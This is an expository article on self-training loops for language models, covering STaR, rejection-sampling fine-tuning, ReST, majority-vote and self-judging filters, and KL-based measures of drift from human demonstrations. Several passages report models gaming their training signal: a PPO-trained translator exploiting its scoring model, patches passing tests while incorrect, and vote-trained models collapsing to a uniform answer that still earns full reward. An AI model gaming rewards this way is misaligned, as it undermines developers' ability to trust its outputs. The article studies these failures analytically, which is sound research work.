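# Training on self-generated data and the cumulative departure from human demonstrations

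## What a self-training loop is and how distance from human data is expressed

A self-training loop is a way of improving a machine-learning model by training it on its own outputs. Developers first train a base model to imitate demonstrations, which are recorded examples of people doing a task, such as written solutions to mathematics problems or the moves of played games. In the first round, they give the base model problems and collect its outputs, usually several for each problem. A filter, which is a rule for choosing which outputs to keep, discards some of them, and the developers train the model on the rest. The updated model then produces the outputs for the next round, and the procedure can repeat for any number of rounds.

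Most current work on such loops concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but the idea is older. *LongZero* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long documents, traces learning without human data back to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing itself, and describes training on checkable answers as the standard recipe for reasoning. The motives are partly economic. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may carry too little information to improve a model further once the model has reached human level in a domain. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), when the model supplies its own data, the hard part shifts from paying people for annotations to designing good generation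 and filtering.

The filter matters because nothing else indicates which of the model's outputs are worth copying. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey filters that range from a known correct answer to a majority vote among samples or the model's own evaluation, and they call filter quality a critical bottleneck. A verifier is a filter that checks correctness against something outside the model, such as a known answer, a proof checker or a program test. A filter's acceptance rate is the share of outputs it keeps.

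A self-training loop generates and scores new outputs each time the model is updated. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from generating a batch of outputs once, filtering it and training on it, in which case the training data stay fixed while the model learns. They describe the loop as three operations. The current model and some seed data produce candidate outputs, a reward step scores or filters them, and an optimisation step uses the outputs that remain to update the model's parameters. The training data are therefore "policy-induced and non-stationary" ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions), meaning that they change because the model changes. In the tenth round, for example, the model learns from the outputs of a model that the previous nine rounds have already altered.

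### Where the human contribution enters

Three sources of data can feed such a loop, and they contain very different amounts of human behaviour. The notation in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference clear. A demonstration is a triple of a task, a worked line of reasoning and an answer, so a model trained on demonstrations learns how people get to the answer as well as the answer itself. A human-made problem with a known answer is only a pair of task and answer. The model supplies the reasoning, and the filter keeps it if the final answer is right, whether or not any person would have reasoned that way. The third source is model outputs, which always include the attempted solutions and in some systems include the problems too.

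"Trained on human data" can mean that people wrote the problems and answers, or that people wrote the solutions the model learns from. A loop that runs on 10,000 textbook exercises with an answer key fits the first meaning, but the model may have written every solution it learns from.

The phrase "trained on no human data" needs the same care. Zhao and colleagues describe a system that invents programming tasks, solves them, and checks both with a Python interpreter. They report that its training uses no external data, which is true of the tasks and solutions in the loop. But the runs start from language models pretrained on a great deal of human writing, and the rounds of self-training then build on that human contribution or move away from it.

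Answers can also enter the loop through the filter. Yang and colleagues list STaR, an early method in which a model learns from its own worked reasoning, as a method that starts from problems alone. But they later explain, when discussing rewards, that STaR keeps a piece of reasoning only if it ends in the known correct answer, which someone had to supply. An inventory of a loop's human data therefore has to cover the filter as well as the training set.

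Here, "demonstration" always means a record of what a person did, but the field uses the word more loosely. Zhao and colleagues allow for demonstrations written by "superior AI models". A model trained on those starts out imitating another model, so its closeness to people depends on how close that other model was.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model often gives different answers when given the same problem twice, so it is useful to describe the model as a probability distribution. The distribution assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn.

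The list of possible outputs is too long to write out, so it helps to sort them into a few classes. Suppose that for one mathematics problem the base model gives a standard correct method with probability 0.24, an unusual correct method with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer with probability 0.75. A verifier that checks answers against the correct one would accept both methods, so its acceptance rate on this problem would be 0.25.

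Training changes the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. There are several ways to measure how far the model has moved, all of which compare its old and new distributions over the same outputs. To illustrate them, we can treat the old model as a fair coin and the new model as a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8.

The density ratio is an output's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. For heads it is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and for tails 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Each output has its own ratio, so this measure is the most detailed of the four but also the least compact.

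Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. For the coins it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It ranges from 0 (identical models) to 1 (models with no outputs in common). A small total variation means that the two probabilities are close for every event, including events that nobody thought to look for.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new model's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the coins, it is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit. At one nat, the new model gives its own outputs, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the old model gave them.

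Under Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, measured in nats. For the coins, this bound is 0.31, just above the true value of 0.30. Once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, the bound is 1, the maximum possible total variation, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

Support is the set of outputs to which a distribution gives probability above zero. Suppose the fair coin never lands on its edge and the new coin does so once in a hundred throws. The density ratio for "edge" is then 0.01 / 0, and the KL divergence is infinite, although the total variation from that event alone is only 0.01.

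Strict support is not much use for language models, because the usual design gives every string of tokens a probability above zero. The practical substitute is empirical support, the set of outputs that a model produces with more than a stated small probability, so that a stated number of samples can be expected to include them. The unusual method in the example has probability 0.01, so the probability that it appears at least once in 300 samples is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An output with a probability of one in a billion is also in the strict support, but 300 samples will almost certainly not contain it.

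### What one number leaves out

These measures can give conflicting results for the same change. The table shows four made-up shifts in the probabilities of the example's base model.

| Change | Standard method | Unusual method | Wrong answer | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More standard solutions | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.4 |
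| More unusual solutions | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.171 | 11 |
| More wrong answers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 1.1 |
| Unusual method lost | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.04 |

Three of the changes have a total variation of exactly 0.10. Yet making the unusual method common costs nearly seven times as many nats as making the standard method more common, because the unusual method started from almost nothing and had to become eleven times more probable. KL divergence is sensitive to that kind of change, and total variation is blind to it. Neither measure separates improvement from decline: the model with more right answers and the model with more wrong ones sit at almost the same distance from the base. (All the figures treat a class as a single outcome. A model that also changed how it wrote the solutions within each class would have moved further than the table shows.)

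The last row is the most worrying. The model has lost a whole way of solving the problem, but the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats. This is because the divergence is averaged over the new model's outputs, which never include the lost method. Averaging over the old model's outputs instead gives an infinite divergence. KL divergence depends on which model comes first, which is one reason it is not a true distance in the mathematical sense.

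*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, distinguishes the two orders of KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the new model's outputs and is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the old one put little. Forward KL averages over the old or target distribution and is large when the new model puts little probability on outputs that are common in that distribution. Developers mostly use reverse KL to keep a model near its starting point, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. The starting point, called the reference model, is usually fixed, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier in the same training. In that case, a small reported KL divergence means that the model is close to a recent checkpoint, but it may still be far from the base model.

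In practice, researchers estimate the distance from samples instead of summing over all possible outputs. The usual method, which Lambert describes, is to sample outputs from the new model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. This requires access to both models' probabilities, so someone who sees only the text cannot do it. The result also depends on which prompts are sampled, because a model may have changed a lot on competition mathematics and very little on letters of condolence.

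The measures above give the distance from the base model rather than from human data. Lambert shows that imitation training, in which a model learns to predict human demonstrations, is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. The training loss equals that divergence plus a constant, the entropy of the human data, which measures how varied and unpredictable people's outputs are. Nobody knows this constant exactly for something as open-ended as written reasoning, so the remaining gap cannot be calculated from the loss alone.

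The full departure from human data has two parts, from human data to the base model and from the base model to the current one, and only the second is easy to measure. Under total variation, the full departure is at most the sum of the two parts, but this bound does not hold in general for KL divergence.

### Why the distance matters

A model that stays close to a safe demonstrator inherits some of that safety, because it will seldom do what the demonstrator would almost never do. Each round of a self-training loop may move the model further from the demonstrator, and filtering for correct answers does not by itself bring it back.

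Some evidence suggests that distance from the starting model tracks real changes in behaviour, though it concerns skills, not safety. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who trained models on new tasks by several methods and then tested how much they had forgotten of their old ones. The KL divergence between the initial and trained models, measured only on the new task's inputs and averaged over the initial model's outputs, accounted for nearly all of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). A measurement on the new task therefore predicted losses on old ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor a loop with little testing. The experiments do not show whether it would also predict the loss of a trait such as honesty.

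Anyone who runs a loop, or who hears that its product is "still basically human-like", should be able to say how far the model has moved, giving a figure with its unit, the starting model, and the problems used for the measurement. A comparison also helps, because any further training changes a model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies loops without a filter, trains a second copy of the starting model on the same number of tokens of fresh human text. The difference between the two copies is then the effect of training on the model's own data.

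They should also be able to say whether the model has moved towards right or wrong answers, whether it has moved towards methods that people use commonly or rarely, and which outputs it now produces less often. They should also know what limits the movement. The limit might be the filter, a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model, the range of outputs the base model could already produce, or just the number of rounds somebody chose to run.

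## Running one round: generate, filter, train

Many self-training loops for language models follow the pattern of the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for problems with known answers. STaR's forerunner was Expert Iteration, a 2017 method in which a fast model learns to imitate the choices of a slower search procedure. STaR replaces the search with filtering.

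The developers need a pretrained model, a large set of problems with answers, and a handful of worked examples that include the reasoning (ten, in one of the experiments). One round then has five steps:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each problem, which is called few-shot prompting, and let the current model write out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the reasoning if the answer matches the known one.
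3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and generate the reasoning again. If the new reasoning ends in the right answer, keep it and delete the hint, so that the training example looks like an unaided solution. Zelikman and colleagues call this step "rationalization".
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, which means training it further on this small dataset.
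5. Start the next round with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

A failed attempt contributes nothing to training, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. To prevent this, rationalization gives the model the correct answer as a hint when it fails a problem, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The answer key then helps to produce some of the training data as well as filter it.

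Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The first task was adding two numbers of up to five digits. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning. The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, which has five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems.

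| How GPT-J was prepared | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the result almost matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is thirty times larger. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, where it produced solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems. These scores are now only of historical interest, but comparing the rows still shows what the loop added to a fixed model.

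The solutions also stayed fairly close to human ones in their number of calculation steps, though this is a crude measure. On the GSM8K training problems, the model used the same number of steps as the human solution between 53% and 57% of the time. When the numbers differed, the model usually took fewer steps, sometimes because it skipped some and occasionally because it solved the problem a different way. It solved one seven-step problem in a single step by ignoring redundant information.

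### When a loop can start

The loop failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the starting model must do better than chance when given a few worked examples. But when guesses are often right, the filter lets through plenty of bad reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, for example, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time.

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when a model can begin to improve in a simplified loop without rationalization. It assumes that each reasoning step depends only on the one before, and that training exactly reproduces the frequencies in the accepted data. Under these assumptions, the model can begin to improve if it beats random guessing at every step, or if it equals random guessing at one step and beats it at all the others.

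The smallest example has two steps with two options each, so two wrong steps cancel out and give the right answer. Suppose the model gets each step right 60% of the time. Both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%, so 31% of the accepted solutions contain two wrong steps. That share falls to 16% after one round of training and 4% after another. If the model instead starts at 50% per step, half the accepted solutions contain two wrong steps, and the share stays at half however many rounds the developers run.

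Chang and colleagues also ran their version on GPT-2, among other models, and report that the results followed the predicted curves. This is compatible with the earlier failure if, as the theory implies, success depends on the model's competence at the steps of the particular task rather than on its size. Anyone planning a loop should first measure the acceptance rate on the actual training problems and read some of the accepted solutions.

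### Three variants from 2023

STaR generates one attempt per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. Later methods sample many attempts and differ in how they use them.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a single round. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem, discarded those with a wrong answer or calculation, removed near-duplicates, and trained the original pretrained model on the human and accepted solutions together. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve. It solved the training problems about 89% of the time, but nearly always in the same way, which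 Yuan and colleagues attributed to memorisation of the human solutions.

The term "rejection fine-tuning" has since also been used for training on another model's samples. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes it as a procedure in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the candidate solutions. The term alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer trained a model on its own samples.

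Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) filters samples by a score instead of checking them against known answers. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine translation, where a sentence can have many correct translations. In the Grow step, the model translates each source sentence many times, and the results join the original human translations. In the Improve step, a separate model trained to predict human ratings scores all of these translations, and the translation model trains on those that score above a threshold. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, several Improve steps follow each Grow step, and the threshold rises each time, from 0.7 to 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1.

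On a German-to-English benchmark, the average score from the scoring model rose from 70.9 out of 100 to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. But people rated the translations after one Grow step highest. The scoring model only approximated human judgement, and it became less reliable as the translations became less like those it was trained to score.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST into a method called ReST-EM, for problems whose answers a program can check. They accepted or rejected each output, left human solutions out of the training data, and restarted fine-tuning from the original model in every round. With Google's PaLM 2 models, they found that training on the model's own correct solutions beat training on human ones in both competition mathematics and programming. In mathematics, this held even when they used only one solution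 per problem from each source, on the same 5,000 or so problems. They suspect that the model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written anyway.

### The loop as expectation-maximisation

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Singh and colleagues start from the probability that an output to problem *x* is acceptable. This is a sum over all possible outputs *y*, far too many to compute, so they work with a lower bound on its logarithm:

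log *p*(accept | *x*) ≥ E<sub>*y*∼*q*</sub>[log *p*(accept | *x*, *y*)] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model with weights θ, and *q* is any helper distribution over outputs. E<sub>*y*∼*q*</sub> is the average over outputs drawn from *q*, and KL is the divergence defined earlier. The method raises the bound in two alternating steps.

The E-step holds the model fixed and chooses the best *q*. When the filter only accepts or rejects, the best *q* is the current model's distribution restricted to accepted outputs and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Sampling and filtering produce examples from exactly this distribution. In the earlier example, the E-step raises the probability of the standard method from 0.24 to 0.96 and that of the unusual method from 0.01 to 0.04, and lowers that of a wrong answer from 0.75 to 0. The standard method is still 24 times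 as common as the unusual one, because the filter accepts every correct solution.

The M-step holds *q* fixed and fits the model to it, by minimising KL(*q* ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>). This is the same objective as in imitation training, except that the demonstrator is now the filtered model instead of a person. For round *t*, the two steps together give:

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmax<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub> E<sub>*y*∼*p*<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(·|*x*)</sub> [ *r*(*x*, *y*) log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

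- *D* is the set of training problems, and *x* is a problem drawn from it.
- θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the weights of the model that generates the outputs, which stay fixed during the round.
- *y* is a complete output, reasoning included.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the filter's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject.
- log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the log-probability of that output under the weights θ that training adjusts.
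- argmax<sub>θ</sub> picks the weights that make the whole average largest, and these become θ<sub>*t*+1</sub>.

If each step is carried out exactly, the bound never falls from one round to the next. But this guarantee covers only the training problems, and real loops have finite samples and imperfect fitting. On the programming benchmark, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

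The formula counts every accepted output once, so a problem with a 90% acceptance rate carries nine times the weight of one with a 10% rate. Unless this weighting is corrected, most of the training in a loop goes to problems the model can already solve.

### Settings for generating and filtering

The more samples the model generates per problem, the more likely a hard problem is to contribute training data. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that every sample fails is 60% with ten samples, 19% with 32, and under 1% with 100. Singh and colleagues took 32 samples per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem.

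Drawing more samples per problem adds variety, but with diminishing returns. For the smallest LLaMA model, Yuan and colleagues counted 1.17 distinct correct solutions per problem from one sample and 5.25 from a hundred. Sampling 100 solutions for each of the 7,473 problems took that model about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 for pretraining. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the sampling took about 4,500 GPU-hours.

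At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its actual probabilities, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. Zelikman and colleagues found that 0.5 and 0.7 made STaR worse, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the written-out sums became nonsense. Yuan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both used 0.7 successfully, probably because their models were stronger and, in Yuan and colleagues' work, the filter also checked the calculations.

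Sampling at a temperature below 1 draws the accepted data from a sharpened version of the model, which departs from the E-step as derived. Singh and colleagues also sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each point. A solution that includes a token outside those 40 will never appear in the training data, even if the filter would have accepted it.

Removing duplicates gives rare solutions a larger share of the training data. If 300 samples contain 72 copies of a standard solution and three of an unusual one, the training set keeps one of each, and the model learns to treat the two as equally common. That may well be desirable, but it changes the base model more than filtering alone would. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, counting 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. Keeping all the duplicates gave similar accuracy but took much longer to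 train, so the number of distinct solutions seems to matter more than the total.

Capping the number of solutions kept per problem reduces the overrepresentation of easy problems in the training data. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with a 90% acceptance rate would contribute about 29 solutions without the cap and 10 with it, while a problem with a 10% rate would contribute about 3 either way.

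The imbalance persists in recent loops. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Qwen2.5 models on a medical exam dataset and found that most of the accepted data came from easy questions. Even the 7-billion-parameter model got all ten answers wrong on more than 500 of about 8,300 questions.

Their remedy is a newer method similar to rationalization. They search each failed attempt for a step that contains the right answer, cut off what follows, and let the model give its final answer from there. The model has reached the answer without a hint, although they use the answer key to decide where to cut. They also discard correct but repetitive solutions, since training on these made the models slower and less accurate. The full method raised average performance by up to 10.9% and reduced the computation needed to generate answers by up to 42.4%.

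### Restarting from the original weights or continuing

The methods above differ in which weights each round starts training from and in whether human or other outside solutions stay in the training data.

| Method | Weights at the start of training | Outside solutions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Original model | None (human examples in the prompt only) |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Original model (one round only) | Human solutions |
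| ReST | Last model | Human translations |
| ReST-EM | Original model | None |
| Zhong and colleagues, fine-tuning version | Original model | 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, another model |

The usual reason for restarting is to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and gets worse at other problems. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing on one PaLM 2 model. The two gave similar results on the programming benchmark used for training, but restarting was substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

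This pattern makes sense because a restart discards the last model's weights, including any damage that earlier rounds did to unrelated skills, but keeps the training data that model generated. If the new model fits that data well, it picks up the earlier rounds' changes from the data and behaves on the training problems much as it would have if the developers had continued from the last model.

Restarting from the base model every round is weak evidence that a model has stayed near human demonstrations. A restart keeps the model closer to the base model if the training is short, because the weights then move only part of the way towards the new data. But the amount of training can grow from round to round. Zelikman and colleagues began with 40 training steps and increased the number by 20% each round. By the thirtieth round on GSM8K, they were training for 7,912 steps after the restart,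 about 200 times as many as in the first round, and they stopped increasing the number there.

Keeping human solutions in the training data gives the model something human to imitate in every round. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the original translations for this purpose. The worked examples in STaR's prompts had a similar but milder effect. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of later rounds, the model's reasoning drifted further from their style. The seed data of Zhong and colleagues can only keep their model close to DeepSeek-R1.

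### Current practice and online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to increase the reward its outputs receive. Online RL updates the model after each small batch of outputs and draws the next batch from the updated model. A self-training loop does much the same thing more slowly. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates the policy gradient, a standard RL method, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so discarding a failed attempt is the same as multiplying its contribution by zero. According to Singh and colleagues, the main difference from online RL is that their loop collects a whole dataset from a fixed model before training starts.

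The slower form takes less compute, and in 2023 it also looked safer. Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO, a widely used online method, on a similar amount of data. PPO scored 71.6, while ReST scored 77.8 with one Grow step. PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which suggests that the model had learned to exploit the scoring model.

More recent work combines the two. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses reward-based filtering to pick promising beginnings of solutions. The model then writes new endings and trains on those with online RL, rather than simply copying the selected text. On several coding benchmarks, this did better than GRPO, a popular online method that scores each output against others for the same problem. Zhong and colleagues similarly add their measure of repetitiveness to the reward in GRPO.

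Current loops also use failures. In Tayal and colleagues' coding-agent example, developers collect both successful and failed attempts at fixing software and train on the contrast between them. Zhong and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a correct solution relative to an incorrect one. In this version, they continue training from the last model instead of restarting, and they measure the change in probability against that model. The reference model therefore changes every round, and no step refers back to the original.

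Online methods also make the number of rounds a poor guide to how much self-training a model has had. ReST-EM ran for about three rounds, each with thousands of problems and many samples per problem. An online run can update the model thousands of times, each time on a small batch. Comparing the two requires the number of outputs generated, the share accepted and the amount of training on them.

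## Choosing the filter: outside checks, votes and the model's own judgement

The filter determines what the model learns from, whichever training method the loop uses. Filters differ most in whether they add information that the model could not have produced by itself. An answer key adds such information because somebody had to work out the answers, whereas the result of a vote among the model's own samples can be computed from the model alone.

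| Filter | What its verdicts add | What it tends to accept wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Facts from outside the model, such as known answers or test results | Right answers with bad reasoning; programs whose faults the tests miss |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | A compressed record of what people preferred | Outputs that resemble what people preferred |
| Majority vote over samples | Nothing from outside | The model's most common mistake |
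| The model as its own judge | Nothing from outside | Mistakes that the model rates highly |

### Checks and ratings from outside

Verifiers are the most reliable of the four, but no kind quite checks for full correctness. An answer checker accepts bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, as in STaR, but most of its other errors are rejections of right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of filter errors and report that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Differences in notation are a common cause. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that had been rewritten but were mathematically identical to the key.

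Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, can accept incorrect programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, a deliberate search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may be a poor translation of the original problem.

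A reward model, which predicts human ratings, can filter outputs that have no answer key, but it inherits the limits of its raters. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that reward models are expensive to train and may give little guidance where the model being trained already does better than people. Reward models can also reward style. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's outputs, 43% of the gain in reward vanished. The same weakness made the translation scores in ReST keep rising after the human ratings had peaked.

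### Majority votes

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual voting procedure. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The updated model then votes on the next batch of problems.

In the running example, the base model is right only 25% of the time, but a vote can still work. Both correct methods lead to the same answer, so that answer has a probability of 0.25. If no wrong answer is that common, a large enough vote picks the right one. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.30, the vote picks that answer, and every solution in the training data is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

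A majority vote can assign mostly correct rewards even when most of its answers are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority was wrong, most of the other wrong answers disagreed with it and so correctly received a reward of 0. This high reward accuracy is of little help to a loop that trains only on accepted outputs, because whenever the majority is wrong, every accepted output is wrong.

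Voting has produced large gains on small problem sets, raising one 7-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Longer training on larger sets tends to fail. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising, and *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines for three Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that ended up answering 0 to problems of every kind, even when its written reasoning had just reached the correct value. These answers all received full reward because the model's samples agreed with each other.

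Gupta and Joshi report that obtaining correct labels from an outside source for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, provided the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

### Self-judgement as sharpening

A model can improve by judging its own outputs, even though the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that self-training cannot give it new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as "sharpening", in which training moves probability towards outputs that the model already rates highly but seldom produces.

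This is possible because a model can easily compute the probability of a given solution, even when finding the most likely one is computationally intractable. Picking likely tokens one at a time may not produce the most likely whole solution, so the model can write many solutions, keep the one it scores highest, and train on it. Afterwards it produces such solutions at the first attempt.

In the simplest version, an output's score is the log-probability that the base model gives it. Let *y*\*(*x*) be the base model's most probable output for problem *x*. Huang and colleagues call a new model π̂ (ε, δ)-sharpened if

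P<sub>*x*</sub>[ π̂(*y*\*(*x*) | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

This means that, on all but a share ε of problems, the new model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the output the old model scores highest. The definition does not require that output to be correct, so sharpening improves accuracy only where it is also a good one.

It also requires the base model to produce its favourite often enough for sampling to find it. The coverage coefficient measures this:

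*C*<sub>cov</sub> = E<sub>*x*</sub>[ 1 / π<sub>base</sub>(*y*\*(*x*) | *x*) ]

If the favourite has a probability of 0.01 on every problem, the coefficient is 100, which is also the average number of samples needed to see the favourite once. A few problems on which the favourite is very unlikely can dominate the average. If the favourite has a probability of 0.5 on 99% of problems and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that draws and scores the same number of samples from the base model for every problem needs, in the worst case, a total number of samples at least proportional to *C*<sub>cov</sub>/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Fine-tuning on the best-scored samples roughly matches this bound when δ is fixed. A variant that adjusts the number of samples to each problem needs a total that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².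 Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can also need fewer samples, under additional assumptions.

In the running example, suppose the wrong answers are scattered, so that the standard method is the most likely output, with probability 0.24. A verifier would keep both correct methods in their original proportions, but full sharpening would raise the standard method's probability to nearly 1 and remove the unusual method along with the errors.

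### The generation-verification gap

Whether a model's favourites are good ones is an empirical question, and Song and colleagues offer a way to measure it before any training. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the outputs after filtering minus the accuracy before:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* [*w*<sub>*g*</sub>]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that generates the outputs, *g* is the model that judges them, *J* is average accuracy, and *f* [*w*<sub>*g*</sub>] is the generator's distribution reweighted by the judge's scores. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. In the running example, a perfect verifier would have a gap of 75 percentage points. A self-judge that accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones would have a gap of only 8 points, because a third of the answers it accepts are right, compared with a quarter before filtering.

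Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of base models, sampling 128 answers per question and asking the model to judge each one. The results depended heavily on the task:

- On grade-school and competition mathematics, medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned before scoring. Small models had gaps of zero or below with nearly every method, although they could solve some of the problems.
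- On trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 point for every Qwen-2 model tested, even one that answered 41% correctly. A model that has never learned a fact cannot recognise it either.
- On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model had an accuracy of 9% and a gap of 17 points, while the smaller ones had gaps near zero. Checking a Sudoku is easy in theory, but the model still has to be able to do it.

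The judges were also too generous. When asked for a score from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. Requiring an output to pass several differently worded judgements usually helped, which suggests that the methods made partly different mistakes. Using other models as judges helps less than their number suggests. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier models acting as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

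### Repeating self-judgement

A self-rewarding model repeats this process. It scores its own outputs and trains on the scores, and the updated model then becomes the judge for the next round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a version in which the score is the current model's log-probability. They show that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability too thinly. After *T* rounds with *n* training examples each, the share of problems on which the model gives its own favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

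(1 / (γδ√*n*)) × [ 1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))<sup>(*T*−1)/2</sup> ]

κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, *c* is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its favourite on any problem, and γ measures the favourite's lead over the runner-up. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues take as the reason that self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

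That conclusion seems too strong. The definition of *c* includes the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/*c*, and the shrinking term is never larger than the constant one. Rounds after the first can therefore at most halve the bound. The guarantee also concerns the answer the final model ranks highest, which may be wrong.

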